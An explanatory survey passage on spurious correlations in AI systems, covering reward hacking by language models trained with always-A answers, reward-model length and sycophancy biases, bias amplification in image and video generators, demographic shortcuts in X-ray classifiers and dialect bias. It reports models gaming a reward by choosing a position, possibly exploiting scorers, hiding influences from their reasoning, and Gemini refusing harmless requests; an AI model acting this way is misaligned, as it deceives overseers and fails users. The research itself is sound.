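Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a counterpart of CoinRun for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten small and medium-sized models on 1,266 of these questions. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

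| Model | Accuracy, varied positions in training | Accuracy, always A in training | Chose A, varied | Chose A, always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 26% | 33% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 31% | 26% | 94% |

Larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and seldom defaulted to A. The affected models sometimes still solved the problem but chose the wrong option. In one example, a model correctly works out that one juice box costs 2 dollars more than another, which is option D, and then chooses A. The estimated rate of this mismatch for Qwen2.5-3B depended heavily on how it was measured. It was 19% when counting cases where the last number in the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong, and 66% when GPT-4.1-mini acted as judge.

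The preference for option A extended beyond mathematics. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the biased versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A between 72% and 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% after unbiased training. The same model chose to earn money by killing people in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B, so it had learned to prefer the position rather than the content. After 200 more training steps with the correct answers in varied positions, it still chose the harmful answer in 70% of samples when that was option A.

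The order of training may have encouraged this. The models first learned to give only a letter, then to give the letter before their reasoning, and only in the last stage to reason first. They could therefore have acquired the habit in the earlier stages, when they had to answer before reasoning. This habit is also a weaker example of a misgeneralised goal than CoinRun, because the CoinRun agent used its skill to reach the wrong place, whereas these models reasoned correctly and then did not use the result.

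### Learned proxy or deliberate exploitation?

A chatbot that pads its answers may have learned a proxy because padding went with high scores in training, and the chatbot now pads whether or not anyone is scoring it. Or it may be exploiting the scorer by predicting what will score well and padding for that reason, even though it could infer that the user wants a shorter answer. More varied training data may correct a proxy, but a model that exploits scorers could adapt to a new scorer.

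Behaviour alone may not distinguish a model with a learned habit of writing long answers from one that exploits the scorer, because both write long answers as long as the scorer rewards length. Telling the model that the scorer now penalises length may not settle the question either. An exploiter should then write less, but so might a model with a learned habit, if it takes the announcement as a request for brevity, and an exploiter that doesn't believe the announcement will continue as before. Even in CoinRun, the agent's path fitted both "move right" and "move to the tall wall at the end", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first.

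A model's written reasoning can help show whether it is acting out of habit or planning to get a reward. The reasoning in the juice-box example never mentions a reward, which fits a habit better. But the tests with hints in the previous section showed that models often leave out what influenced them, so the absence of any mention of the scorer is weak evidence that it had no influence.

### Corrections and the errors they leave

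The simplest correction for length is to subtract a penalty from the score. Lamparth and colleagues tried this while training Llama-3.2-3B, subtracting up to 8 points per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy had changed during training without the penalty, so the penalty was the cause. They explain that hedges take up words and reward models give confident answers higher scores, so a policy penalised for length drops the hedges. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work towards the right one, in which case brevity itself would account for part of the lost accuracy.

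A correction can also look successful when it is judged by the wrong statistic. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that removes the overall relationship between length and reward. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, measured on pooled answers to all questions. But among answers to the same question, the four newer models then tended to give shorter answers higher rewards, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias. The second comparison matters more because a policy chooses between answers to one question.

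Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal representation h of an answer. They find the average difference between, say, padded and concise answers, scale it to a direction p of length 1, and remove some or all of that component:

h_corrected = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, this reduced the average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same mathematics question from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the best of 64 answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The team considers this no meaningful loss, but they allow a drop of up to 5 points, which is as large as the spread among the five leading reward models. The method failed for sycophancy, where reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks. For stated confidence, applying the method at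 full strength raised the correlation between preferences and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

Counterfactual pairs can reveal the fault more directly. *SWAY* (2026) measures sycophancy in language models by changing only the user's stated stance and comparing how often the model agrees. Similar pairs can be added to a reward model's training data, but the original correlation remains in the rest of the data. In the length example, suppose developers add as many pairs of equally good long and short answers as there were original pairs, with the preferences split evenly. The longer answer is now preferred in 57.5% of all pairs, and a reward model that uses only length still scores it 0.30 higher. With β = 0.1, the chatbot would pad 95% of its answers. A reward model that can also detect thoroughness would do better, because the added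 pairs show that length without thoroughness does not make an answer preferable.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, penalising sycophancy reduced sensitivity to users' stated opinions. The researchers also fitted a version of the reward model in which a behaviour listed as undesirable can never raise the score. Both corrections work only for behaviours that someone has listed.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can establish that a correction worked, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. With identical test results, the same corrected reward model can improve one chatbot and harm another, depending on the answers each tends to write. Developers therefore have to train or select with the corrected score and then measure both quality and the other suspected features in the resulting answers. The team surveyed 30 published corrections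 and found none for which all of this was reported. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting. For 12, it rose, but other biases were not adequately tracked. For the remaining 13, the change in quality after optimisation was not measured.

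## How do image and video generators reproduce spurious correlations?

An image generator has no correct label to predict, so it can reproduce a spurious correlation without any single image being wrong. If it puts every duck on a lake, each picture is still a good response to the prompt "a duck". Correlations in the training data cause trouble in two situations. First, the prompt may leave an attribute open, such as a doctor's gender, and the generator fills it in with whatever usually accompanied the rest of the prompt in the training data. Second, the prompt may ask for an unusual combination, such as a duck in a desert, and the generator draws the usual one anyway. One picture is enough to reveal the second problem, because a lake behind the duck contradicts the prompt. A preference for male doctors shows only in the proportions over many pictures, and calling it an error requires a view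 about what those proportions should be.

### Where the correlation enters

The image generators in the studies below are mostly diffusion models, which learn by the denoising described earlier. The noisy copy of each training picture is a mixture:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The value a runs from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). The network learns to estimate the noise, which is equivalent to estimating the original picture. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. If 80% of the training pictures captioned "a doctor" show men, a network that has learned the task perfectly will draw men for that prompt 80% of the time. The component that reads the prompt can add its own bias. Stable Diffusion, a family of open generators, relies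 on CLIP to match text and images, and *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) notes that biases in CLIP can carry over into the pictures.

Developers usually add classifier-free guidance, which makes pictures match the prompt more closely at the cost of variety. They randomly drop the caption from some training examples, as *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) explains, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the rule for combining the two estimates:

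guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

With a guidance scale w of 1, this is just the estimate with the prompt. A higher w exaggerates everything that distinguishes pictures for this prompt from pictures in general, whether or not the user asked for it. In an idealised version, guidance changes the probability of each picture to

P_guided(picture) ∝ P(picture) × (P(picture | prompt) / P(picture))^w

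The ratio in brackets measures how well a picture fits the prompt. Suppose that men and women are equally common in pictures made without a prompt, and that pictures of men fit the prompt "a doctor" four times as well as pictures of women. With w = 3, the generator draws 4³ = 64 men for every woman, so men make up about 98.5% of its pictures of doctors, compared with 80% of those in the training data.

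Real guidance only approximates this idealised distribution. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proves that neither of two standard sampling methods produces it. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives what guidance does produce in a simplified model. In that model, pictures for the prompt form several clusters at the same distance from a centre, and pictures without a prompt form a single cloud around it. If there are two clusters on a line that hardly overlap and hold 80% and 20% of the pictures, the solution implies that the smaller cluster's share after guidance is Φ(−0.84√w), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

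| Guidance scale w | Smaller group's share, idealised formula | Smaller group's share, exact solution of the simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3.0% |

Guidance still shrinks the minority here, but much less than the formula predicts. In other settings, guidance may not shrink the minority at all. According to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026), earlier theoretical work found that guidance recovers the ordinary distribution for the prompt in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. Theory therefore gives a reason to expect amplification, but it does not predict how large the effect will be in a working generator.

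The formula also shows that guidance amplifies the difference between pictures made with and without a prompt, which doesn't always amplify the majority. If men make up 70% of the people in unprompted pictures but only 60% in pictures for "a teacher", then w = 3 lowers their share of the teachers to about 38%.

### Prompts that go against the training data

Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, studied prompts for unusual combinations. When they asked for a butterfly in a bee's hive, the generator often drew a butterfly on a flower. A butterfly can be in a hive, but the generator associates butterflies with flowers, which don't belong there. When they asked for a woman writing with a dart, both "writing" and "dart" influenced the region around her hand, but "writing" had the stronger influence, so the generator drew her with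 a pen.

The team used three sets of prompts: Whoops!, with 500 descriptions of scenes that defy common sense; Whoops-Hard, with 100 especially hard prompts from that set; and ContraBench, with 40 new prompts that ChatGPT proposed and people filtered. GPT-4o graded how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 20 to 100. The table shows results for two generators, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1, with and without the team's fix, Stage-Aware Prompting (SAP).

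| Generator | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| SD3 with SAP | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |
| FLUX.1 | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX.1 with SAP | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |

On simple prompts without a contradiction, FLUX.1 scored 93.5. The gap overstates the effect of learned associations, because the team picked the Whoops-Hard prompts for their difficulty and some are hard for other reasons. For example, one Whoops! prompt asks for a glove with six fingers, and generators are generally bad at drawing exact numbers of objects.

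A diffusion model sets a picture's layout and main colours in the first few steps and can't revise them later. Given the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", FLUX.1 produced a night sky with a moon almost immediately. SAP has a language model write a substitute prompt that avoids the association with night, in this case with a dog and a bird. The generator uses it for the early steps and switches to the real prompt once the daylight is set. The finished picture then shows a wolf and a bat at midday. So the generator could draw the combination, but its association of howling wolves with night had prevented it.

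GPT-4o both wrote the substitutes and graded the pictures, which could favour SAP. However, 61 people also compared pictures in pairs, and they preferred SAP to plain FLUX.1 for accuracy 81% of the time. The method depends on the language model detecting the contradiction and finding a good substitute. Bad substitutes caused 63% of the failures the team analysed, and the generator's limits caused another third.

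With a commercial generator, nobody outside the company can check how rare a combination was in training. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, controlled this by training small diffusion models on coloured digits. (They presented the work at the ICLR workshop under the title *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them*.) They asked for a digit and a colour in two ways. Either the model received both conditions at once, or it made a separate noise estimate for each and added them:

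combined estimate = estimate for digit + estimate for colour − estimate without conditions

This addition is valid only if digit and colour are independent given the picture. The table shows how often the result had the right digit and colour.

| Combinations in the training data | Both conditions at once | Separate estimates added |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All, some much rarer than others | 99.98% | 86.10% |
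| Only some (tested on the missing ones) | 33.14% | 7.40% |

The second row shows that when rare combinations were present in training, the model drew them reliably on request, so in this setting an imperfect correlation did not stop it from following an explicit instruction. It failed when the correlation had no exceptions. A model trained on CelebA faces failed in the same way. Its training data included many men and many smiles but no smiling men, and it produced a smiling man in only 2.5% of attempts.

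An uneven correlation did matter when the prompt didn't specify a colour. When prompted for just a 4, the standard model produced colours with an entropy of 1.71 bits, about as much variety as three equally common colours. Ten equally common colours would give 3.32 bits.

Gaudi and colleagues also argue that diffusion models violate independence even when all combinations are equally common. They cite a divergence of 0.16 between the model's joint and separate predictions, but a divergence can't be negative, so any small estimation error makes it positive, and 98% accuracy suggests that the violation is minor. However, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues report in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* that diffusion models at certain stages of training can produce new combinations of features, even when those features were correlated in all the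 training samples.

### Splashes in generated videos

Video generators have to get the consequences of events right as well as the appearance of objects. In *VACT*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's Sora for one video of a stone thrown into a swimming pool and another of a feather thrown in. Sora showed an obvious splash in both. Nearly every object that people film falling into water makes a splash, so the training videos probably contained few exceptions from which Sora could learn that weight matters.

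To test this more widely, the team had a language model describe 20 everyday scenarios as sets of yes-or-no causes and outcomes. In the pool scenario, density determines whether the object sinks, and density, size and speed together determine the splash. Varying the causes in the prompt gives approximate counterfactual pairs. The team tested ten generators from about 2023 to early 2025, including Kling, Gen-3 Alpha and HunyuanVideo, and used a vision-language model to answer questions about each video.

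The outcomes were right for the causes in the prompt in 53% to 59% of cases, while always answering "splash" would score 50%. This was partly because the generators often got the causes wrong too. They followed the prompt on each cause only 58% to 64% of the time, so a "small, slow" object might come out large and fast. The outcomes were right for the causes visible in the video in 70% to 76% of cases.

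That higher figure doesn't necessarily show any grasp of physics. The team balanced the prompts so that each outcome should occur half the time, but the videos may not be balanced. If 70% of them show a heavy, fast object, a generator that always adds a splash scores 70%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the generators do produce fixed outcomes, because the outcomes were about equally consistent whether the team grouped the videos by intended causes or by visible ones. The judge, itself a vision-language model, might also report a splash that isn't there, though the team checked manually and found most of its answers reliable.

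### Gender and skin tone by occupation

The best-known measurements of open attributes concern jobs. In 2023, Bloomberg journalists used Stable Diffusion to make 300 pictures for each of 14 occupations. Women appeared in about 3% of the pictures of judges, while 34% of American judges were women. People with darker skin appeared in 70% of the pictures of fast-food workers, while 70% of those workers in the United States were white. This second comparison is rough, because skin tone and the census category "white" are different measures, but the shortage of women in the pictures of judges is hard to explain as a measurement problem.

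These figures compare the pictures with the American workforce, so they don't show whether the generator amplified a bias or faithfully copied its training pictures, which come from the web. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's output with its training data. At first the model seemed to amplify the association between gender and occupation considerably. But much of this apparent amplification arose because the training captions often mention gender and the test prompts did not. Accounting for such differences reduced the amplification drastically.

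To illustrate the mismatch, suppose the training data contain pictures of 70 male and 30 female engineers. The captions for 20 of the women say "female engineer", and the other 80 captions just say "engineer". Men appear in 70 of those 80 pictures, or 87.5%. A generator that copies its data perfectly will therefore draw men 87.5% of the time for "an engineer", and a researcher who compares this with the overall 70% will report amplification. The user gets the same result whatever the cause, but the cause matters for choosing a repair. Better captions might help in this case, while changing the guidance would not address the cause.

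More recent work finds that guidance adds to the bias too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the total into two parts:

total bias = (share at scale w − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

They call the first bracket guidance bias and the second model bias. In the idealised example with doctors, with w = 1 as the reference and an even split as the target, men have a model bias of 30 points and a guidance bias of 18.5. The team found that bias in FLUX.2, an open generator from late 2025, grew as they raised the guidance scale. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had debiased also moved away from its target at scales other than the one used for the correction. A fairness score measured at one guidance scale may therefore not hold at another.

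The results of Seshadri and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues are compatible. A generator can mostly reproduce the proportions in the training pictures that match a prompt, and still exaggerate the majority when someone raises the guidance. Researchers could separate the two effects in a given model by comparing its output at w = 1 with training pictures that have matching captions, then raising w. Outsiders can do this with open models, but they usually have neither the training data nor control of the guidance for the closed generators that many people use.

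Earlier studies cited by Kim and colleagues found stronger amplification for occupations associated with men than for those associated with women, a finding that still has no settled explanation. The idealised formula would produce this difference if unprompted pictures showed more women than men. For example, with 70% women in unprompted pictures and w = 3, an occupation with 80% men would rise to 99.7% men, while one with 80% women would rise only to 92% women. This account fits Kim and colleagues' observation that amplification is smaller when prompted and unprompted pictures have similar proportions.

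### Repairs that change the generator

Kim and colleagues use that observation in their fix, StayFair, which replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with one shifted towards "male" or "female" until the proportions are about the same at the lowest and highest guidance scales. If the pictures for "a doctor" and for the shifted prompt are both 80% men, then men and women fit "a doctor" equally well relative to the shifted prompt, and raising the fit to any power leaves the split at 80 to 20. StayFair stops the drift but doesn't change the proportions at the reference scale, so a developer who wants a different split also has to change the model. The method also requires someone to name the groups in advance and be able to recognise them in pictures.

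Kim and colleagues prove that a related method, which uses a separate classifier to guide the generator, keeps the target proportions constant if the classifier's scores have the same distribution in every group. Equal average scores don't guarantee this. Suppose two equally common groups both have an average score of 0.5, but every picture in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.9 and half 0.1. With w = 3, the average of the cubed scores is 0.125 for A and 0.365 for B, so B ends up with about 74% of the pictures. A group whose scores vary more can dominate because some of its pictures fit the prompt very well.

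CoInD, the repair by Gaudi and colleagues, changes training instead. It adds a penalty whenever the estimate for two conditions together differs from the sum of the separate estimates, so the model learns to treat the attributes as independent. On coloured digits with missing combinations, this raised accuracy with added estimates from 7.4% to 52.4%. When all combinations were present but some were rare, the variety of colours for a plain 4 rose from 1.71 to 2.63 bits. The gain was much smaller on faces, where smiling men appeared in 8.6% of attempts instead of 2.5% when the model received both conditions at once. With added estimates, the two older methods produced smiling men more often than CoInD (24.2% and 10.6%, against 8.8%), though their pictures looked less realistic. CoInD assumes that the attributes are independent in the world the pictures should depict, and that every attribute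 value appears somewhere in training. The first assumption holds for digit and colour but would not hold for age and grey hair.

Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, try to avoid retraining from scratch. Their method, DR-Diff, fine-tunes a finished model and gives rare combinations more weight:

weight = P(label) / P(label | attribute)

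new training target = old estimate + η × weight × (true noise − old estimate)

In a dataset with equal numbers of doctors and nurses, where men make up 80% of the doctors and women 80% of the nurses, a female doctor gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and a male doctor 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Sakurai and Yamanishi call the method's property "pseudo" doubly robust, after "doubly robust" estimators in statistics, which give the right answer if either of two components is right. Here the components are the old model and the weights. If the old model is already right, bad weights do no harm. The property is only "pseudo" doubly robust because, if only the weights are right, the update moves in the right direction but may not give the right answer.

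They prove that the error falls as long as η times the weight stays below 2. They set η to 1 and cap the weights at 1.9, so the female doctor's weight of 2.5 exceeds the cap. The guarantee is also weakest for rare combinations, where the correction matters most. With unlimited data and a network that fits its targets perfectly, the remaining error is (1 − η × weight) times the old one. A weight of 1 removes the error, but a weight of 1.9 leaves an error 90% as large as the old one, with the opposite sign. Any larger benefit for rare combinations has to come from how real networks learn from limited data, so the case for the method rests more on the experiments than on the theorem.

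Those experiments used two artificial datasets. The table gives the median distance between generated and true data for rare combinations, where lower is better.

| Method | Clusters | Swiss roll (a spiral in ten dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.73 | 4.79 |
| With classifier-free guidance | 1.56 | 4.08 |
| Trained from scratch with weights | 0.70 | 3.77 |
| DR-Diff | 0.72 | 3.66 |

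DR-Diff matched the weighted model after 40 additional passes through the data, while training from scratch took 100 to 200. On the clusters, neither did noticeably better than the ordinary model. Guidance doubled the error on the clusters, which Sakurai and Yamanishi attribute to a pull towards common combinations. It helped on the spiral, however, so it doesn't always hurt rare cases.

DR-Diff assumes that the recorded attributes account for every bias linking the label to the output, and that every combination has some chance of occurring. The second assumption looks doubtful in the cluster test, where one target lies in a region with essentially no training data. The tests covered tables and numerical representations of text, but not images, so whether DR-Diff would help an image generator is unknown.

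### Gemini and the choice of a target

An easier fix is to instruct the system to vary the people it draws. In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini showed how this can go wrong. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures that included Black and Asian people in uniform, and other historical prompts produced similar results. Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people within days and began to restore them that August. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, explained in a blog post that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google did not publish the exact mechanism, but the pictures are what one would expect from a general instruction to diversify people regardless of the prompt.

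In the terms used for classifiers, the tuning treated ethnicity as a spurious feature everywhere. Ethnicity is spurious for "a doctor", but it is part of what makes a picture of a soldier in a particular army in a particular year accurate. CoInD's penalty would cause the same error if applied to nationality, year and ethnicity, because it also assumes that these attributes are independent.

People disagree about what the generator should aim for when a prompt leaves the attribute open. Kim and colleagues name the distribution of the data and an even split as two possible targets, and their formula accepts either. The choice can determine whether a generator counts as biased. If 34% of the judges it depicted were women, it would have no bias relative to the American judiciary in Bloomberg's comparison but a 16-point bias relative to an even split.

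Pictures that match real-world proportions are accurate as a set. But someone has to choose which country and year to match, and web pictures are a poor record of either. Matching also means that most users won't see small groups. If 34% of the judges pictured are women, a user who asks for four separate pictures has a 19% chance of seeing only men. An even split lowers that chance to 6% but misrepresents the profession's makeup, which matters if someone uses the pictures to show who judges are.

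When a request is specific, following it avoids both problems, and the beehive and the 1943 soldiers are both failures to do so. But this rule doesn't determine what to show someone who types "a judge" with no particular judge in mind. The system could ask the user or offer several varied pictures, but software that needs a single picture with no person present still has to use some default.

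## Who is harmed when the shortcut tracks a person's group?

Chest X-ray classifiers and programs that screen job applications make decisions about particular people, unlike a default picture of a judge. If such a model uses a shortcut that tracks age, sex, race or dialect, it makes most of its mistakes on people for whom the correlation doesn't hold. Controlled tests show that changing such features can change models' decisions. It is less clear how much of the measured inequality in error rates comes from shortcuts, because other causes can produce the same gaps.

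### Equal error rates, demographic parity and worst-group accuracy

Fairness researchers usually use "group" for everyone who shares an attribute such as sex. A demographic group of this kind contains two groups in the sense of worst-group accuracy, for example women who are ill and women who are healthy. Write A for the attribute, Y for the truth (1 means ill) and Ŷ for the model's answer. Then:

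miss rate for a = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a)

false-alarm rate for a = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

equal error rates (also called equalised odds): both rates are the same for every a

demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every a

Two demographic groups have four error rates between them, and worst-group accuracy is 1 minus the largest of the four. The fairness definition instead compares the rates with each other. No gap can exceed the largest error rate, so a worst-group accuracy of 95% limits the gap to 5 points, but one of 65% allows a gap of up to 35 points.

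Below that limit, the two measures can move in opposite directions. In the hypothetical case below, 20% of men and 20% of women are ill, and every model raises false alarms for 10% of healthy people.

| Model | Ill men detected | Ill women detected | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in miss rates | Men flagged | Women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 60% | 60% | 10 points | 22% | 20% |
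| Uneven improvement | 90% | 65% | 65% | 25 points | 26% | 21% |
| Levelled down | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 points | 19% | 19% |

The uneven improvement helps both sexes and raises worst-group accuracy, but it widens the gap from 10 points to 25. The levelled-down model satisfies both fairness definitions by missing more ill people of each sex. For a diagnosis, the uneven improvement is clearly better than levelling down. The gap matters more when people compete for a fixed number of places, as in hiring, because an advantage for one applicant reduces another's chances.

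Demographic parity ignores who is ill. If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease, a model that diagnoses every patient correctly violates it. Demographic parity makes more sense where nobody has a trustworthy record of the right answers, since error rates can't be computed without one.

### Whether X-ray models use what they encode

Neural networks can predict a patient's age, sex and self-reported race from a medical image far better than radiologists can. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether networks that diagnose disease use this information. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. They also used five other X-ray collections and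 checked their main results on images of skin and eyes.

To measure what a network encoded, researchers froze its internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's demographic group from them. The features strongly encoded age, race and sex. The networks' rates of underdiagnosis, in which a model misses a disease or declares an ill patient healthy, also differed between groups. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 reached 30 points.

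A network might encode age because bones look different in old people, yet diagnose a collapsed lung without using age. Yang and colleagues therefore compared many networks and found that those that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy X-rays, and 0.59 for sex in detecting collapsed lungs. They conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts. The correlation supports this but doesn't prove it, because the networks differed in their training settings, and a setting could increase both the encoding and the gap.

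A more direct test of whether a model uses demographic information is to remove it. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained 200 small classifiers on the frozen outputs of three foundation models, BiomedCLIP, DINOv2 and RAD-DINO. When they erased the demographic information that a linear classifier could read from those outputs, the gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups shrank. This suggests that the classifiers had used the information, although the erased directions may also have carried signs of disease that are more common at some ages. Erasure did not make it harder to tell whether a patient had been in the training set, so it does not solve the separate privacy problem.

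Newer systems can add unfairness at other points. *DUCX* (2026) studies agents that call several chest X-ray tools, and divides the overall disparity by source: the agent's exposure to tools, its transitions between them, and the language model's reasoning. Making the classifier fair would not remove the disparity from the other sources.

### Corrections that fail at another hospital

The corrections that Yang and colleagues tried worked well on data like the training data. Ordinary training left a 20-point gap between the youngest and oldest patients in the rate of missed enlarged hearts. Two methods closed this gap with little change in the model's overall ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones. One gives more weight to the groups with the highest error, and the other trains the network to remove information that a second network could use to identify the patient's demographic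 group.

The team then tested the Boston networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that diagnosed well in Boston also did well elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between a network's age gap in Boston and its age gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs and groups defined by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

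A simple identity explains how a fair model can become unfair without any change to the model:

gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + (rise in error for group 1 − rise in error for group 2)

One network trained on the Californian images misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy about equally often. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of 3.2 points. A correction at the first hospital removes only the first term of the identity.

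Across 42 tests on outside data, choosing the networks that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps than choosing those with the smallest gap on data from the training source. This makes sense, because a network that doesn't represent race can't apply one hospital's correlation between race and disease at another. The extremely small p-values for this result are less informative than they look, because they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resampled averages for each selection method, and such p-values shrink as researchers draw more resamples. The evidence on race is also narrow, since only the Boston and Californian collections record it.

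In 2024, Yang and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical AI on outside data. A hospital may therefore be relying on fairness figures that the developer measured on different patients.

### Dialect as a cue

Language models can infer a person's likely background from how they write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people judge speakers of different dialects. They gave 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts such as tweets in African American English or standard American English, then asked the models about the speaker without mentioning race. In one setting the texts were counterfactual pairs, translations of each other such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".

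The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the five strongest stereotypes of African Americans in surveys of Americans from 1933 and 1951. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked openly about African Americans, their strongest associations were all positive, but their strongest associations with the dialect were all negative. Training on human feedback seems to have changed how the models respond to explicit mentions of race, but not how they respond to the dialect.

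The models were also less likely to match speakers of African American English with a job. Over 84 occupations, the average association score was −0.046 with a standard deviation of 0.053, where zero means no preference. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about four in five occupations were more strongly associated with standard English. The jobs least associated with African American English, such as professor and economist, require a degree. In a hypothetical murder trial, the models chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

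Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain it. But a single tweet gives a model almost no information besides the dialect. Dialect might matter less when the model also has a full job application, and these experiments do not measure how much less.

More recent studies find that the problem persists, though they measure different things. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models linked text in both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative housing-related adjectives than text with the same meaning in standard American English. Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige in Nigeria, sometimes had the opposite effect, so the models may respond to a dialect's status as well as to its speakers' identity. *Side-by-side Comparison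 Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models compared two texts directly than when they rated each one separately, which matters because employers choose between applicants.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how models continue a text. All six models assigned higher probability to a continuation in standard English than to one in African American English, even after a passage in African American English. This could simply reflect how much standard English is in the training data. When the models had to choose between two continuations after such a passage, Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, but Gemma-3 chose African American English 63.4% of the time. A model that assigns higher probability to standard English may serve some users worse, but this test doesn't show that it judges them.

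### Tone and typing errors in medical questions

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing style changes the medical advice that language models give. They altered 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, each in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. They gave the original and altered versions to GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med. The table shows how advice about managing a problem at home changed for six of the alterations. The figures are percentage points above the variation that occurred when the models answered the original text again.

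| Alteration | Advice changed either way | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language, such as "wow" and "really" | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language, such as "maybe" | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

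Colourful language had the largest effect. Its direction is surprising, since words like "really" and "very" should, if anything, make symptoms sound worse. But a language model rewrote these messages and may have changed more than their tone. The lower-case result is easier to interpret because a simple rule changed only the case of the letters. Typing errors made the advice less stable, but their 1.0-point shift towards less care was within the margin of error.

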